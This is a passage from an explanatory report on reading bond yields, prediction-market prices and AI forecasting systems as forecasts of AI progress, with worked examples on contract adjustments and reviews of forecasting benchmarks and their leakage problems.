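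The short windows reduce the risk that other news affected the result. Christensen and Rudebusch also removed the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. This makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to safer government debt, because the effect Kung, Lustig and Paron describe would mostly show up in that extra return. But the study does not independently confirm Andrews and Farboodi's result, because it uses the same bond market and nearly the same dates.

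It also doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the increase. The method counts only what investors learn within a day of a release. If they change their minds gradually, as they use the models and read companies' earnings reports, the effect will appear on other days, which is when r* rose.

### Reaction, anticipation and the direction of the effect

Even if AI releases did cause yields to fall, this would be a reaction to news rather than foresight. The decline usually began ten to 15 trading days before the release, but investors may already have heard about the finished model, because companies often let outsiders try one early. The testing organisation METR, for example, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

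Yields predicted the change in AI only if they moved before most people knew that such models were possible. Two good places to look are May 2021, when Google described its conversational model LaMDA, and April 2022, when it published a paper on PaLM, the model from which it later developed Minerva. Christensen and Rudebusch left both dates out because few people outside the field noticed the announcements at the time. That is a sensible choice for a study of how investors respond to news, but it means the study can't show whether anyone in the bond market anticipated the change.

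Nor is there an agreed direction in which yields should have moved:

| What investors come to believe about AI | Effect on long-term real yields | Account |
|---|---|---|
| It will make nearly everyone much richer | Up | Chow and colleagues |
| It is more likely to cause extinction | Up | Chow and colleagues |
| It makes future growth less certain | Down | Chow and colleagues |
| Wealth will determine who controls AI labour | Up | Maresca's 2025 model |
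| Shareholders will gain while bond buyers' incomes fall | Down | Maresca's 2026 model |
| The rich will gain most and save much of it | Down | Caballero |
| It will improve the government's finances | Down | Kung, Lustig and Paron |
| Companies will borrow more to invest in it | Up | Barr |

Someone who sees yields fall after an AI model release can't infer what investors believe without first assuming an account of how AI news affects yields. The falls that Andrews and Farboodi found count against the simplest version of Chow and colleagues' argument, in which good news about AI raises yields. They are weaker evidence for the accounts in which yields fall, because economists proposed several of those to explain a result they already knew. For those accounts, the releases up to 2025 are in-sample data. Releases from late 2026 onwards could provide a fair test if economists state in advance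 which way yields should move under each account.

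## How to turn a market price into a forecast of AI progress

Interpreting an event contract's price requires less theory than interpreting a bond yield, but the price still needs several adjustments before it can be used as a forecast about AI. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system passes a certain test of mathematical research within three years. The contract resolves according to a prize committee's decision, and a Yes share costs 30 cents.

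### From the price to the event

Start with the rules for settling the contract. If the committee would recognise a real success only 60% of the time and would never announce a false one, a 30% chance of an announcement implies a 50% chance of success (0.30/0.60). More generally,

chance of the event = (price − f) / (h − f)

where h is the chance that the source reports a success that has happened, and f is the chance that it reports one that hasn't. If f is 5% instead of zero, the answer falls to 45%.

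Nobody publishes h, so the reader must estimate it from the rules and the source's past behavior. It should be much lower if the system has to be open source, or if the committee has been silent for years. When h is very low, the price contains almost no information about AI. For example, at a price of 1 cent, an h of 2% implies a 50% chance of success, while an h of 4% implies 25%. The olympiad contract that ended near zero after two laboratories had reached gold probably had a very low h.

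The next step is to check how firm the 30-cent price is. The last trade may be weeks old, so the standing offers are a better guide. If the best offer to buy is 26 cents and the best offer to sell is 34, the event's chance could be anywhere from 43% to 57%. If a few hundred dollars would move the price by ten cents, the price may reflect one person's opinion. A distant deadline adds more doubt. If the market pays no interest, a trader who needs a 5% annual return and thinks Yes has a 30% chance of paying has no reason to trade between 26 and 40 cents.

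It is better not to correct the price for known biases, though the true figure is probably somewhat lower. No study has estimated a correction for technology contracts at this price and horizon, and there is little basis for choosing between the estimates for finance and politics. Any correction would apply to the 30 cents, before the division by 60%, because researchers measured these biases by how contracts settled. The slope that Le found for Kalshi's finance contracts would lower the price to 27 cents and the event's chance to 44%, while the slope for politics would lower them to 19 cents and 31%.

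### A trend forecast with room for a break

The next step is to make a second forecast without looking at the price. Suppose recent scores on the test, extended for three years, imply a 20% chance of success. A break from the trend would raise that to 80%, and a break has a 10% chance of happening in time. The forecast is then

0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 26%

The table changes one input at a time.

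| Input | Starting value | Values tried | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Yes | 30¢ | 26¢ to 34¢ | 43% to 57% |
| Chance that the source recognises a success | 60% | 80% to 40% | 38% to 75% |
| Chance of success on trend | 20% | 10% to 40% | 17% to 44% |
| Chance of a break | 10% | 1% to 30% | 21% to 38% |
| Chance of success after a break | 80% | 50% to 100% | 23% to 28% |

The price is the only input anyone can look up. The trend comes from data, but it depends on which years the reader uses and how the reader extrapolates from them. The other three inputs are guesses. The 10% is especially hard to defend, because AI Impacts' rate for large discontinuities would give well under 1% over three years. However, a much smaller jump could pass the test, and the jump on MATH in 2022 was worth only about seven and a half years of progress.

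The allowance for a break should be added only to the trend forecast. The market price already includes the chance traders give to a break, so adding another 10% would count it twice.

The market forecast of 50% is far above the trend forecast of 26%. If 26% is right, the contract is worth 16 cents. The trend formula gives 50% only if the chance of a break is 50%. Traders may know about an unreleased model, or they may expect the committee to be more generous than the reader does. The price may also be wrong. If further research doesn't settle the matter, the reader can average the two forecasts and get 38%, or, if the market is thinly traded, give it a quarter of the weight and get 32%. Because the weight is a guess, the forecast should include the range as well as the average.

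### Contracts that might do better

Paying interest on collateral and using chains of short contracts both address the concern that locking up traders' money keeps prices from reflecting their beliefs. In Maresca's simulations, paying interest removed most of the loss of accuracy caused by a long horizon. Chains of short contracts don't seem to have been tested.

A contract can also pay according to a score instead of a yes-or-no milestone. If it pays one cent for each point that the best AI system scores on a 100-point benchmark, its price is roughly the average score that traders expect. Traders who foresee a big jump earn more the bigger it is, and nobody has to choose a threshold that a slightly harder exam could have put out of reach. But the average can hide a small chance of a big jump. The price could be 26 cents because everyone expects about 26 points, or because traders see a 90%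 chance of 20 points and a 10% chance of 80. Contracts that pay $1 if the score exceeds various thresholds can distinguish these cases. A contract with a threshold of 50 would cost almost nothing in the first case and 10 cents in the second.

Like other contracts on outcomes, a ladder partly addresses the complaint about traders' models, because traders can bet on a break without knowing what will cause it. But it doesn't give them foresight. Hypermind's forecasters gave a full range of scores for MATH and still missed the jump.

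Subsidies address thin trading. In Hanson's standard subsidised market-maker, the sponsor chooses an amount, b, that sets how much money it takes to move the price. A trader who raises the price from 5% to 50% and holds until settlement gains b × ln(0.50/0.05) if the event happens and loses b × ln(0.95/0.50) if it doesn't. If b is $10,000, the gain is about $23,000 and the loss about $6,400. A trader who believes the chance is 50% expects to make $8,300, which would pay for a few weeks of research but not for an experiment. The sponsor can lose at most about $30,000. SciCast used this type of market-maker but paid in points, so it doesn't show how much research real money would buy.

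Conditional markets ask what will happen if something else happens first. They could make traders think through a future that their usual model leaves out. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why exchanges have been slow to offer them: they have to refund everyone when the condition fails, and sports betting attracts more customers. The prices are also easy to misread as effects. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and legislators are more likely to restrict AI when it is fast:

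| Progress | Chance of a restrictive law | Chance of the milestone without the law | Chance with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Slow | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The law makes the milestone ten points less likely in both rows. But accurate conditional prices would be 48 cents if the law passes and 37 cents if it doesn't, because the law is more likely to pass when progress is fast. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the law speeds up AI.

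None of these designs can price an event that nobody has described.

### AI forecasters in live tests

An AI forecaster can answer a question without a contract, a trading partner or ten years of locked-up capital. Most are language models with software that guides them through research. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Such systems could also help with the adjustments above. A reader can ask separately for the chance of the event and the chance that the contract pays, then compare the two to estimate how reliable the resolution source is.

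The bots' live forecasts in 2026 were impressively accurate. Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions that resolved between January and May. The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

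People and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about 50 questions. An AI system came third in spring 2026. In early July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. AI systems then finished first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. With so few questions and so many entrants, luck strongly affects the ranking. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results".

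AI systems have made money from event contracts too. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio from June, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Luck is an unlikely but possible explanation for the second gain. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying a stake 55,000 times is at most 1 in 55,000, so if a million people each risked $35, on average at most about 18 would succeed. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat it because his AI had already taken the easy money. AI traders may therefore keep prices accurate on short contracts but avoid ten-year ones, which lock up their money just as they lock up anyone else's.

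### The frozen human baseline and copied prices

The most disputed result comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the models. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, so the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it.

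The superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a single past measurement of people who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams are known to do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasts, but the institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

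Good Judgment's other objection, which matters more to someone reading market prices, is that half of the questions come from prediction markets and crowd-forecasting sites, and participants see the current price or crowd forecast. An earlier model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the figures it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, therefore tested whether each entry improved on the figure shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that figure, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the 2024 superforecasters came closest, and each looked better than the market when tested alone.

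Dominus also compared the institute's own basic models with and without the price, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |

These models lacked the research tools of the best systems, so the first row understates what AI can do alone. An unreviewed preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about newer models. If an AI sees the price before giving a second opinion, averaging its answer with the 30 cents may just count the 30 cents twice. It is therefore better to withhold the price, although a system that searches the web can still find it.

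### Why tests on past questions flatter the system

Live tests are slow, so developers often ask a model about events that have already happened and tell it to use only earlier information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers leak.

The way questions are chosen can reveal their answers. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040, and already knows the answer. It must be yes, because nobody could know it was no until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another had this problem.

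This kind of leak is particularly serious for technological milestones. Suppose researchers collect 100 questions on whether something will happen by 2036, and five of the events have happened by 2026. If they keep only the questions with a known answer, they are left with five, all answered yes. A system that always answers 95% gets a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0025 on those five. If 20 of the 100 events eventually happen, the same answers on the full set would score 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

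Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. The pages may have been old, but the pandemic had probably affected how the search engine ranked them. A model's stated cutoff date is also unreliable. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when told that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting that month between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed the visit. Instructing a model to forget doesn't reliably help either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

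A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did this with text from before 1931, then measured how surprising nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found a similar rise around its own models' cutoff dates. These results suggest that the models lack most later knowledge, but not that they can forecast. Some later information still got into talkie, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

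### Whether anyone has tested them on breaks

Levine and colleagues propose asking such models to come up with inventions from after their cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. This would come close to testing them on technological breaks, but Levine and colleagues have not reported such a test. The nearest existing test is in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and put them to six models.

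GPT-5.4 did best at choosing the method behind an advance from four options, getting 79% right. But no model was right more than 53% of the time about whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, and always answering no would have scored 57%. Given the same information on 100 AI advances, people got 73% of these yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%, though GPT-4o is an old model and some of the people may have partly remembered the results.

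The models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four months to more than two years. Part of this error may arise because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster in January 2024 correctly believes that an advance is equally likely to come at any time in the next 60 months, and so predicts the midpoint, 30 months away. The test includes the advance only if it comes in the first 27 months, and the average wait for such advances is 13 or 14 months. The predicted date would therefore be more than a year too late on average, even though the forecaster's belief was correct.

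Most of the advances were ordinary research papers rather than technological breaks, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to scientific paradigms. They also didn't test the specialised systems that did well in the summer of 2026. No one seems to have published a test of AI forecasters on a set of technological breaks.

Forecasters' record on AI progress gives some reason for doubt. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Like the surprises in the 2022 tournament, these misses may amount to one large error rather than many. But the usual forecasting method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts slightly, is badly suited to breaks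 from past trends. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots says that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most questions, but it would have lowered a forecast of the jump on the MATH benchmark.

An AI forecast is therefore probably closer to the 20% trend figure in the worked example than to the 26% that allows for a break. A reader could ask the system for a forecast that assumes no break, then add the allowance separately. But that is a conditional question, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help either. According to the institute's researchers, the system just raises every AI-related estimate without working out what would follow from faster progress.
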